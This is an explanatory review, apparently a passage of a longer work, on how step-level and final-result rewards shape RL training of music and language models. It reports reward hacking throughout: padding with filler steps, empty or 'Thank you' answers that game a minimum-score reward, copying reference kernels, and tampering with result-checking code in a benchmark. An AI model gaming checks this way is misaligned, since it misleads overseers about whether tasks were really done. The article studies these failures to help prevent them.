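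Liu and Tang found that 23% of the trained model's melodies used three pitches or fewer, compared with 29% before training and none of 299 Irish tunes. The share of melodies in which most notes repeated the previous note fell from 8.5% to 1.2%. In a larger model, Qwen3-8B, trained with the same reward, that share rose from 41% to 52%. The checks neither reward nor penalize this kind of repetition, so whether training increases or reduces it seems to depend on the model. Liu and Tang ran no listening test, and they warn against treating success on the checks as a measure of quality.

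A check can also have loopholes in what it does cover. The text of each melody includes a label for its key, and a model could label a tune in C major as G major, so Liu and Tang's program also analyses the notes. They later noticed that the gate could let through a second voice and some formatting errors, so they applied a stricter gate to the saved melodies. The three main trained models lost none of their successes, so those successes hadn't depended on the gaps.

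A learned judge can respond to qualities that nobody knows how to program, but its mistakes are harder to anticipate. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a judge whose choice between two clips matches people's preference 71% of the time. It is right about 97% of the time when its scores for the two clips are far apart, and no better than chance when they are very close. Small gains in such a score are therefore weak evidence of better music.

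The same judge tended to give higher scores to music with singing. In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues describe a model meant to write instrumental music that learned to add voice-like sounds. They had trained it to produce clips that match a requested score, without reinforcement learning, so a judge's mistakes can distort a model's output under other training methods too. Scoring only the instrumental part of each training clip brought the output much closer to real instrumental music.

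Direct measurement of a musical property is usually a better reward than a language-model judge's score. Wang and colleagues trained a generator to follow a requested tempo, key or set of instruments. Rewarding it with a beat tracker's measurement doubled its tempo score, while using a language-model judge achieved about a quarter of that gain. For key, direct measurement raised accuracy from about 4%, the level of chance, to 13%. Rewarding the generator with the judge's score for key raised that score but didn't improve accuracy. The comparison is somewhat biased towards direct measurement because the same measurement served as both reward and test.

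Overall quality has no such measurement, so a judge can still be useful there. Seven listeners preferred Wang and colleagues' best model to the untuned one in 36 of 52 comparisons.

SMART's judge and Liu and Tang's checks score each piece on its own, so unlike Wu and colleagues' discriminator, they can't penalize patterns that are overused across pieces. SMART had only the KL penalty and a short training run to keep its pieces varied.

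## Language models rewarded for each reasoning step

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem in written steps, and a designer can reward each step much as RL Tuner rewards each note. But a step can be correct and still add nothing to the solution. Depending on how the designer combined the step rewards, models have learned to pad their solutions, to write them as a single step, or to stop solving the problem at all.

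### Process reward models

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution and not only its final answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the score for step i as

r_i = R(p, τ₁ … τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ)

where p is the problem and τ₁ to τᵢ are the steps so far. Some process reward models estimate whether the step itself is correct. Others estimate the chance that a solution continuing from that step will reach the right answer. The difference matters because a useless step can be perfectly correct without improving that chance.

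The main attraction of a process reward model is that it can give a low score to just the step that went wrong. But the labels needed to train one are expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRM800K, a widely used collection, took 800,000 human judgements of single steps to cover about 12,000 problems.

Process reward models are good at choosing between finished solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick the best of 1,024 solutions to each problem in a standard test set. Its picks were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt. In reinforcement learning, unlike in this test, the model that writes the solutions can adapt to the scores, and Liu and colleagues find the advantage over outcome rewards less clear there.

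### Ten filler steps

Suppose pens cost £3 and notebooks cost £5, and a model has to find the price of four pens and two notebooks. It writes four steps: the pens cost £12, the notebooks cost £10, the total is £12 + £10, and the answer is £22. The process reward model gives each step 0.9, so the rewards sum to 3.6.

Now the model adds ten correct steps such as "12 is an even number". Each also gets 0.9, so the total rises to 12.6. The table compares the sum with two other ways to combine the scores. In the flawed solution, one of the four steps is wrong and gets 0.1.

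| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus ten filler steps | 12.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Four steps, one of them wrong | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| The same, plus ten filler steps | 11.8 | 0.84 | 0.1 |

Under the sum, the padded wrong solution earns more than three times as much as the short correct one. Each further filler step adds another 0.9, so this is a positive loop, and would be even if the model received the whole sum at the end. Under the mean, padding a sound solution has no benefit, but filler makes an error count for less. Filler does not affect the minimum.

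Gao, Xu and colleagues reported this kind of padding in 2024, when they found models repeating correct but unnecessary steps.

### Training on the sum

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialized in mathematics, on about 8,000 problems, using scores from their process reward model as rewards. When they added up the scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Training still collapsed when they also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems.

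In the paper's example of this failure, the model had learned to plan without solving anything, rather than to pad its solution. Given a sum of three trigonometric terms, it described seven steps, such as rewriting each term and combining the constants, but never calculated the result.

Summing the step rewards can train a model to favor planning over calculation, because the reward model gives wrong steps negative scores and plans are harder to get wrong than calculations. Suppose three planning steps score 0.9 each, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −0.5. The total is 2.2, but the plan alone would have earned 2.7. Each step is credited with its own reward plus all later ones, so the first planning step gets 2.2 and the calculation gets −0.5. Training then makes the planning more likely and the calculation less likely.

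Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, did see repetition. They used an ordinary process reward model and PQM, which learns to rank the steps of a solution against each other. With both, the reward rose quickly during training while the solutions became very long, a score for how often the same runs of words recurred came close to its maximum, and accuracy on test problems fell.

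The four measurements are more convincing together than separately. A rising reward could mean that the model is improving, and long solutions could mean that the problems are hard, but falling accuracy rules out both explanations here.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

When people use process reward models to choose between solutions, they often rank each solution by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues brought the same rule into training and called it min-form credit assignment. If w is the step with the lowest score, the return from step t is

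G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

In the planning example, all four steps now get −0.5, so training no longer favours the plan that led to the wrong calculation.

In practice they use a softened minimum. They multiply each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with T = 0.1 and weights that add up to 1, then sum the weighted scores as usual. The flawed pen-and-notebook solution gets a total of 0.101, and adding ten filler steps raises it only to 0.103.

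The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks. Each trained model is the best version saved during its training, except the one trained on the sum.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores, at update 80 | about 30% |
| Minimum step score | 49.3% |
| Correct final answers | 48.3% |
| Minimum step score, plus final answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

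The minimum clearly works better than the sum. The last row's advantage is less certain because nearly all of it comes from one benchmark, AMC23. On the other four, the last three rows average between 45.3% and 46.0%. But the combined reward also did best with two other starting models, beating final answers alone by 2.7 and 3.8 points.

The minimum also has a weakness, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it. A plan with no solution still has a minimum of 0.9, and a reply of "Thank you" that scored 0.95 would beat the complete solution to the pen-and-notebook problem. At around update 270, the model trained only on the minimum began writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Its process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The reward model scores each step from the problem and the steps so far, so it could not penalize these answers for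 ending there. Training failed this way in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. In the main experiment, rewarding final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented it.

### Too many steps, or only one

Rahman and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but their process reward model is itself a language model that writes a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. They tried four ways to turn its output into a reward. One was

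0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

where k of the n steps are correct and y is 1 if the verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise.

If one of four steps is wrong, the first term is worth 0.30. Adding ten correct filler steps raises it to 0.37. Padding every solution therefore raises the average reward as long as some solutions contain errors, and the model learned to pad. At training step 80, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps, using two of them to convert two numbers to base 10. At training step 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same answer and used nine for the same conversions. Of the four formulas, this one gave the lowest accuracy.

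Another formula had the opposite effect, and the model learned to put its whole solution inside a single pair of step markers. The formula divides each step's reward by the number of steps, so a correct solution earns 1 in total however many steps it has. The method then subtracts the average step reward from every step. If that average is 0.1, the solution loses 0.1 for each step, so the first step of a correct solution gets credit for 0.9 when there is one step, 0.6 when there are four, and −0.4 when there are fourteen. The method also rescales these numbers, which doesn't change their order.

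Cheng and colleagues had the same problem when they subtracted an average once per step. Their program starts a new step at every blank line, and the model stopped writing blank lines. They fixed this by calculating the average over the maximum number of tokens, which is the same for every solution. In both projects the model controlled where each step ended, so it could change its reward without changing the mathematics. A melody agent has less opportunity to do this, because each step is one note.

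### Clipping

Clipping lowers any reward above a limit to that limit. A limit of 0.5 wouldn't stop padding with extra steps, since four steps at the limit would earn 2 points and fourteen would earn 7. To remove the incentive, the designer has to keep every step's reward at or below 0, for instance by subtracting a threshold from every score and replacing any positive result with 0.

With a threshold of 0.9, the sound solution earns 0 and the flawed one loses 0.8, with or without the filler. With a threshold of 0.95, each step that scores 0.9 subtracts 0.05, so padding slightly lowers the total.

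But an empty answer also earns 0. Clipped rewards can penalize bad steps, but they don't reward solving the problem, so they have to be combined with a reward for the right answer. If that reward is 1 point and the threshold is 0.9, the sound solution earns 1, the empty one earns 0 and the flawed one loses 0.8. A model that often makes mistakes might then score higher by not answering, so the size of the penalties still matters.

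### Paying for changes in accuracy

Filler earns points in the earlier examples because it is correct. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, instead reward a step for making the right answer more likely. Their program cuts the model's reasoning at words such as "however", "so" and "wait", which tend to mark the start of a new step. At each cut it has the model stop reasoning and answer several times, and calculates the share of correct answers. The reward for a step is the change in that share:

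d = accuracy after the step − accuracy before it

This is much like SeqGAN's rollouts, except that a program checks the answers against the known solution.

Suppose the model gets the pen-and-notebook problem right 30% of the time before its first step, and 50%, 70%, 90% and 90% of the time after steps one to four, respectively. The rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, for a total of 0.6. Ten filler steps that leave accuracy unchanged add nothing to the total, wherever the model puts them.

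On real problems, accuracy often stays the same for many steps and then jumps, so most rewards would be 0. Yue and colleagues therefore added a look-ahead rule that gives a step with almost no effect part of the next large change in accuracy, if that change comes soon enough. The share shrinks with each step in between.

This rule leaves a small loophole. Suppose it looks three steps ahead and multiplies the reward by 0.7 for each step of distance. If the model inserts its ten filler steps just before the third real step, which raises accuracy by 0.2, the three filler steps nearest to it earn 0.14, 0.10 and 0.07. The total reward rises from 0.6 to about 0.91. The gain is limited because the other seven filler steps earn nothing, and the rule also requires a minimum distance between cuts.

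The loophole doesn't seem to have mattered much in practice. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on two benchmarks and the average number of tokens per answer. All three trained versions also received a reward for the final answer.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.4% | 4,960 | 28.8% | 12,605 |
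| No step rewards | 82.3% | 3,968 | 29.0% | 11,111 |
| Changes in accuracy, no look-ahead | 81.1% | 2,990 | 28.8% | 8,638 |
| Changes in accuracy, with look-ahead | 82.2% | 2,400 | 29.2% | 7,065 |

In this study, step rewards made the solutions much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, and the look-ahead rule made them shorter still. Yue and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 to look for ineffective steps in answers to 500 problems. It found them in 312 answers before training and 126 afterwards. They checked its judgements against 50 answers they had labelled themselves and considered the judgements generally trustworthy, though not precise about individual steps.

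The method needs problems with known answers, and it has to generate several extra answers at every cut.

### Linking the steps to the final answer

Zhang and colleagues used a learned reward model but tied its step scores to the outcome. Their model estimates h(t), the chance that the reasoning goes irreparably wrong at step t, given that it hadn't done so before. The chance that the final answer is right is then

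S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

The reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)), and these rewards add up to log S. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so no step can have a positive reward. If each of the four steps in the pen-and-notebook solution has a 0.9 chance of being right, their rewards total −0.42. Ten more such steps would lower the total to −1.48. A filler step with no risk of error would have a reward of zero.

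The reward comes from potential-based shaping, with log S, the logarithm of the chance of success, as the potential. But the final potential isn't subtracted at the end, so it stays in the language model's total reward. The reward therefore makes maximizing log S the goal, instead of guiding the model towards some other goal. If the reward model estimates too high a chance of success for a wrong answer, training will still favour that answer.

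In their experiments, the model trained this way didn't fall into repetition or lose accuracy. It averaged 48.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when trained with an ordinary process reward model and 43.7% when rewarded only for correct final answers. Some of the benchmarks are small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, accuracy was 43.3% without the reward for correct answers and 33.3% with it, a difference of three problems. The new reward model differs from the ordinary one in both its training and the sign of its rewards, so this comparison alone doesn't show which difference prevented the repetition.

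A simpler way to tie the process to the outcome is to withhold the process reward whenever the outcome is wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with critique models, which compare two answers, write criticisms of them and choose the better one. With only two options, a model can often choose correctly for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave flawed criticisms in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly. So the reward was 1 point for a correct choice, plus up to 1 more if the criticisms resembled a person's, and nothing for a wrong choice.

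In long training runs, the critique models wrote the same criticism again and again. Their responses became extremely long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

This can happen even though a wrong choice earns nothing. Suppose a correct choice earns 1 point and the bonus adds 1 more. A model that chooses correctly 80% of the time and earns the bonus in 30% of those cases averages 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 points. If it chooses correctly 70% of the time but earns the bonus in 90% of those cases, it averages 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33. Withholding the bonus after a wrong choice limits how much accuracy the model can give up and still score higher, but doesn't reduce that amount to zero.

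The process reward here is a single score for all the criticisms together, so the copies didn't each earn a separate reward. They may have raised the measure of similarity instead. That measure, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's points that match a person's) with recall (the share of the person's points that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

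Suppose a person makes four criticisms and the model makes five, two of which match. Recall is 0.5, precision is 0.4 and F1 is 0.44, slightly below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. If the model repeats one matching criticism five more times and the program counts every copy, precision rises to 0.7 and F1 to 0.58. An earlier version of the reward used recall alone, and the model wrote far too many criticisms because an extra one can never lower recall.

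### Penalizing repetition

Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the language model that measures similarity to first check whether the critique makes the same argument several times. This check can catch a repeated argument even when the wording differs, if the model applies it reliably.

A check that looks only for repeated text is easier to avoid. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards and trained a general-purpose model on them together with rewards for correct answers. At update 361, the answer checker first accepted long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and by update 365 training had collapsed.

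Giving repetitive solutions 0 points for the answer instead of 1 didn't help much, because the detector looked for identical stretches of text and the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms.

In the pen-and-notebook example, a penalty of 0.9 for every exact copy would cancel the copy's reward under the sum. But the model could write "12 is an even number", then "12 is divisible by two", then "half of 12 is a whole number". These steps would avoid the penalty and still earn 0.9 each, so the total would again reach 12.6. RL Tuner's penalties left similar gaps. A penalty for repetition is more useful once the designer has changed the reward so that extra filler earns nothing.

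The KL penalty didn't prevent these failures either. Cheng et al. and Rahman et al. both used a weight of 0.001, the same low value as in the live accompaniment system GAPT, so we can't infer much from their results about what a heavier penalty would do.

### Where step rewards help

Feedback on steps can still be useful. On one benchmark, Cheng and colleagues reached the same accuracy with the minimum rule as with rewards for final answers, in about 30% as many updates.

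The benefit can be much larger when a model almost never finds the right answer. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem: how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0? The model gave the right answer, 117, in 3.9% of attempts before training and in 10.2% after training with a reward for the right answer alone. When it also got partial credit for reaching any of five milestones in the solution, it answered correctly in 92.2% of attempts.

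This is a favourable case for step rewards. The researchers built the milestones from the known solution to that one problem, and with only five milestones, the model could gain little reward by adding filler. The experiment shows that partial credit can lead a model to a solution it would rarely find otherwise, but it doesn't test whether a general process reward model could do the same for thousands of problems. The researchers also trained another copy of the model beforehand to avoid the right answer. With partial credit, its average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem.

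Partial credit can help even when a model receives it only once, for the finished text. In a second task, a model had to produce a particular film quotation, which it did about 0.5% of the time before training. A reward only for the exact words raised this to 10%. A single score for the finished text, based on how few edits would turn it into the quotation, raised it to nearly 50% because it distinguished near misses from complete failures. However, a model that already knew the quotation did worse with the edit score than with the exact-match reward, probably because close approximations earned almost as much.

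Rahman and colleagues also got good results by checking every step but giving a single reward. Their reward model explains its judgement of each step before giving a verdict, and only the verdict determines the language model's reward. On three benchmarks, average accuracy was 41.1% with this reward, 34.0% when the reward model labelled the steps without explaining them, and 33.5% when it gave a verdict without checking the steps. On six benchmarks, the version with explanations scored 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on known correct answers, and the gap was about the same when they averaged over 16 answers per problem.

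One of their step-based formulas scored even higher on the three benchmarks, at 44.0%. It rewards only the correct steps of accepted solutions and penalizes only the wrong steps of rejected ones. But without a penalty on the number of steps, the solutions kept getting longer. The reward model judged these long solutions poorly and marked few steps wrong, so the formula gave rejected solutions little penalty.

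The single verdict also had a loophole at first. In one response, the language model failed to solve a problem about walking speed, then added and solved an unrelated, much easier exercise, multiplying a small matrix by −½. The reward model gave the whole response full marks. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on the test problems then fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues closed the loophole by rewarding only responses that contained exactly one marked answer and nothing after it.

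## Language models rewarded only for the final result

Some of the best-known reasoning models learned without any reward for individual steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on mathematics and programming by checking little more than its final answers (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The method worked very well on those problems, and Yang and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing this kind of training. But a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, and models have also earned the final reward without doing the task.

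### What DeepSeek rewarded

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning directly. It named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each finished response earned

reward = accuracy + format

with equal weight on the two parts. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the answer with the known one and gave 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the code on test cases. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two markers, but the content of the reasoning didn't affect the reward.

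Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its responses also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although it wasn't rewarded for doing either. DeepSeek had left the reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that the Go program AlphaGo found its famous "Move 37" because its reward didn't prescribe how to play.

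The reward also didn't measure readability, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly less accurate.

### Why DeepSeek didn't reward the steps

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks. Language models tend to exploit the reward models during large-scale training, and retraining the reward models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project's history, adds two objections that DeepSeek's report raises to process reward models. In general reasoning, a single step is hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

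The models that put a whole solution into one step, or stopped writing blank lines, illustrate the first difficulty. On the second, *DeepSeek-R1* points out that a model reasoning at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial response predicts the final reward poorly. The fifth note of "Frère Jacques" was hard to judge for the same reason.

The objection about exploitation applies equally to terminal rewards when a learned model judges the finished response. DeepSeek used such models to judge helpfulness and safety, which no simple program can check. It found that longer training on their preference scores could lead to reward hacking, so it used those scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage. R1-Zero's success shows that terminal rewards from a reliable checker can work at scale, but it doesn't show that process rewards would have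 done worse.

DeepSeek also avoided a less obvious per-step reward. PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, so a longer response can accumulate a larger penalty. DeepSeek thought this might keep responses from growing. It used GRPO, which applies the penalty separately from the reward.

Another argument against rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself is that, in experiments Yang and colleagues cite, strong penalties for undesirable reasoning taught models to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking text.

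### A study in which process rewards didn't help

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, trained three small Qwen models on two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model has to work out the price of a restaurant dish from a list of comparisons between dish prices. The researchers removed a necessary comparison from half of these puzzles, so the right answer was "Unknown". In the other, the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules.

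None of the many process rewards tried gave a useful signal for any of the three models on either kind of puzzle. The designs divided the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit markers. They scored the steps with a language model, by matching intermediate values to the known ones, or with a measure based on entropy. Some rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, and some mixed the two rewards. Even a plausible reward for one kind of puzzle didn't suit the other.

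Liu and colleagues describe these attempts without giving figures, so we can't tell whether some came closer than others. Their result is still striking because matching intermediate values should be fairly reliable on puzzles like these, where a program has access to every price.

Rewarding the final result didn't work on the price puzzles either. After training with GRPO, all three models answered "Unknown" every time, so they got every unanswerable puzzle right and every answerable one wrong, for an overall accuracy of 50%.

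### When every attempt fails

GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, so a model learns nothing from a solvable price puzzle if it gets every attempt wrong. But it does earn a reward for answering "Unknown" on the half of the puzzles that are unanswerable. Once the model answers "Unknown" to every puzzle, all its responses to a given puzzle earn the same reward, so it stops learning.

If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question, which gives:

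| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that all 16 attempts fail |
|---|---|
| 15.6% | 7% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

The first row uses the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 before training. Problems vary in difficulty, so the model would fail some much more often than this accuracy implies, but DeepSeek began with a model that could already solve some hard problems.

Liu and colleagues addressed the lack of signal by adding a correct worked solution to each group of five attempts. If the attempts all earn 0 and the worked solution earns 1, the solution has an advantage of about 2.2 and each failed attempt about −0.45, so the model can learn even when it solves nothing itself. On the price puzzles, this raised the three models' accuracy from 50% to 61%, 66% and 99%. On the if-then puzzles, their accuracy rose from 50–78% to 78–86%.

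Training on easier puzzles first, another remedy, brought the two larger models to 94% and 97% on the price puzzles but left the smallest at 50%. The 3-billion-parameter model failed when the easier puzzles had eight prices instead of five. Both remedies kept the reward for the final result, so models that lack successful attempts don't always need step rewards. But the first remedy requires a worked solution to every training problem, and the second requires puzzles that the model can already sometimes solve.

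### One score for every token

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training penalizes a correct step when a later mistake makes the final result wrong. If the model makes a mistake and later corrects it, training makes both the mistake and the correction more likely.

These errors partly cancel over many responses. Suppose half of a model's solutions begin with a sound step and are right 60% of the time, while the other half begin with a mistake and are right 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.4, so before any rescaling, the sound step gets an average credit of 0.2 and the mistake gets −0.2. Training therefore favours the sound step on average, even though 40% of the solutions containing it are wrong and count against it. The model needs many attempts to learn this, and more when a step has little effect on the final answer.

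### Copying the reference program

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained models to write kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. Each task came with a working reference program, and the model had to write a faster replacement. An incorrect kernel earned 0, and a correct one earned

0.3 + (running time of the reference program / running time of the new kernel)

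In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often reused the reference program instead of writing a kernel. The copy gave the right results, so it passed the correctness check. If it ran at the same speed as the original, it would have earned 1.3 points.

Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model can't write a correct kernel, the copies may be the only responses with a positive reward. GRPO then reinforces them strongly. If one of 16 responses is a copy that earns r and the rest earn 0, the average is r/16 and the standard deviation is r√15/16. The copy's advantage is

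(r − r/16) / (r√15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.9

The value of r cancels, so cutting the reward for a copy from 1.3 points to 0.1 would make no difference here. To remove the incentive, the designer has to give no reward for the copy.

The researchers switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, which could find honest solutions more often. It still took a shortcut on tasks that combined several operations, rewriting the simple ones and leaving those most worth speeding up to the existing software library. The researchers then gave 0 points to any response that used the library's functions for the calculation.

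### Comparing rewards for the same task

The Kevin project also compared rewards for writing kernels. When Baronio and colleagues gave partial credit for code that compiled or ran, the model concentrated on those goals and produced kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct.

Suppose a kernel earns 0.2 points for compiling and 1.3 more for being correct. If a serious attempt compiles half the time and is correct 5% of the time, it earns 0.165 points on average, while a trivial program that always compiles earns 0.2. The model therefore earns more by abandoning the task, even though there is no loop, because the compiling reward is given only once.

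Without partial credit, many kernels that needed only a small correction earned 0, which made the model less likely to write similar ones. The model's reward stopped improving after about 50 updates.

Baronio and colleagues therefore let the model revise each kernel after seeing the test results. This raised the question of how to reward a failed attempt that led to a good kernel later. They considered giving each attempt its own score, giving every attempt the best score in the run, and giving each attempt its own score plus the discounted scores of later attempts. For a run of four attempts with invented scores and γ = 0.4, the credit would be:

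| Attempt | Own score | Best score in the run | Own score plus discounted later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.30 |

Using only an attempt's own score gave no credit to early attempts that led to fast kernels. Using the best score did not account for what each attempt had contributed and made learning less efficient. The researchers chose the discounted sum for their final model, Kevin.

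They tested each model with 16 runs of eight attempts per task. For each task, they compared the speed of the fastest correct kernel with that of the reference program.

| Model | Tasks with a correct kernel | Average speed relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56% | 0.53 |
| Trained on single attempts | 82% | 0.85 |
| Kevin, trained on revisions | 82% | 1.10 |

Practice at revising kernels made the kernels faster but didn't make correct ones more common. The difference in speed isn't due to the reward alone, because the model trained on single attempts had no practice at revising.

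In principle, the discounted sum also rewards repetition. If the model submits the same kernel four times and earns 1.3 each time, its first attempt gets a credit of 2.11. If it fails three times before producing a kernel that earns 3.3, the first attempt gets only 0.21. Baronio and colleagues also tested using the largest discounted score instead of the sum. At γ = 0.8, that would favour the riskier run, giving its first attempt 1.69, compared with 1.3 for the first attempt in the repetitive run.

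Yet the sum with γ = 0.4 did best over eight attempts, although the alternative did better with fewer. The number of attempts was fixed, so the model couldn't increase its total reward by prolonging the run, and a faster kernel still received a higher reward at every attempt. Summing rewards doesn't always lead to useless repetition, even when repeating a success is rewarded.

Kevin produced repetitive nonsense when training went on too long. The nonsense first appeared in the last attempt of a run and then spread to earlier ones. It would fail the correctness check, so the reward probably didn't cause it. KL penalties with weights of 0.001 and 0.01 slowed learning without making the model more stable. Limiting update size and changing how training adjusted for response length delayed the problem until about update 100.

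### Rewards that depend on length

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* first rewarded models only for correct answers. Their responses grew until many exceeded the 16,000-token limit, and accuracy fell. The paper then made the final reward depend on length as well. A correct answer earned more if it was short, and a wrong answer lost less if it was long, to encourage the model to think for longer about problems it couldn't yet solve. Reaching the limit carried a separate penalty.

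Suppose a right answer earns 2 points if it is very short and 1 if it is just under the limit, while a wrong answer earns −1 or 0. If the model has a probability p of being right and extra length doesn't improve it, the expected rewards are

short response: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

long response: p

The long response earns more whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.25, the short response averages −0.25 and the long one 0.25. The model gains as much from padding as from useful reasoning of the same length, unless the reasoning makes it more likely to be right.

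With enough training, the model started to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of solving them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches. Low accuracy increased the pressure towards longer responses and led to more repetition, as the example predicts. Although the model received its reward only once, at the end, repetition still increased that reward by making the response longer. The toy melody agent had a similar incentive when its terminal score rose with every extra leap.

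The researchers added a penalty for repeated runs of words, which shortened responses and improved results on other tests. The penalty worked better when applied only to the repeated tokens than as a single deduction for the whole response. If 50 tokens in a 1,000-token response are repeats, a single deduction also penalizes the other 950. The most effective design combined a final reward for the answer with per-token penalties for repetition.

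*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that models exploited rewards for longer responses. When its researchers instead rewarded complex reasoning actions, they capped how many could count, much as Andre and Teller capped the credit for kicking the ball. Penalizing length isn't always a safe alternative. Baronio and colleagues found that a length penalty made their kernel-writing model worse.

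### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

A model trained on final results might also take shortcuts in tasks it has never seen. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on long computer tasks, such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. The models could do the work honestly, but they could also skip required steps, use answers left in nearby files or tamper with the code that measured their results.

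DeepSeek-V3 took such shortcuts in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero took them in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The two models share a base model, but DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example responses and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning.

The overall gap between R1-Zero and V3 is too large to be chance. Thaman's description of the test implies about 275 scored steps and chains of steps per model, so R1-Zero took about 38 shortcuts and V3 one or two. The results for each kind of task are less convincing, because V3 has a shortcut rate above zero in all four, which doesn't seem possible with only one or two shortcuts.

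Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models differ in more than reinforcement learning. V3 was also trained on example responses, which might have discouraged shortcuts, while R1-Zero was not. Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of a broader training process for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which took no shortcuts in the standard tasks. The benchmark also has no version of R1-Zero trained with process rewards, so it can't show whether the timing of the reward mattered.

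Harder versions of the tasks offered the same shortcuts but took more work to solve without them. The rate of shortcut-taking rose to 22.3% for R1-Zero and 3.9% for V3, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts in 1.8% of cases. This fits the Kevin project, where the weaker model copied the reference program because it couldn't write a correct kernel.

Thaman also tested the models after restricting their access to files and making the checks stricter. Across all models, the share of cases with a shortcut fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%.
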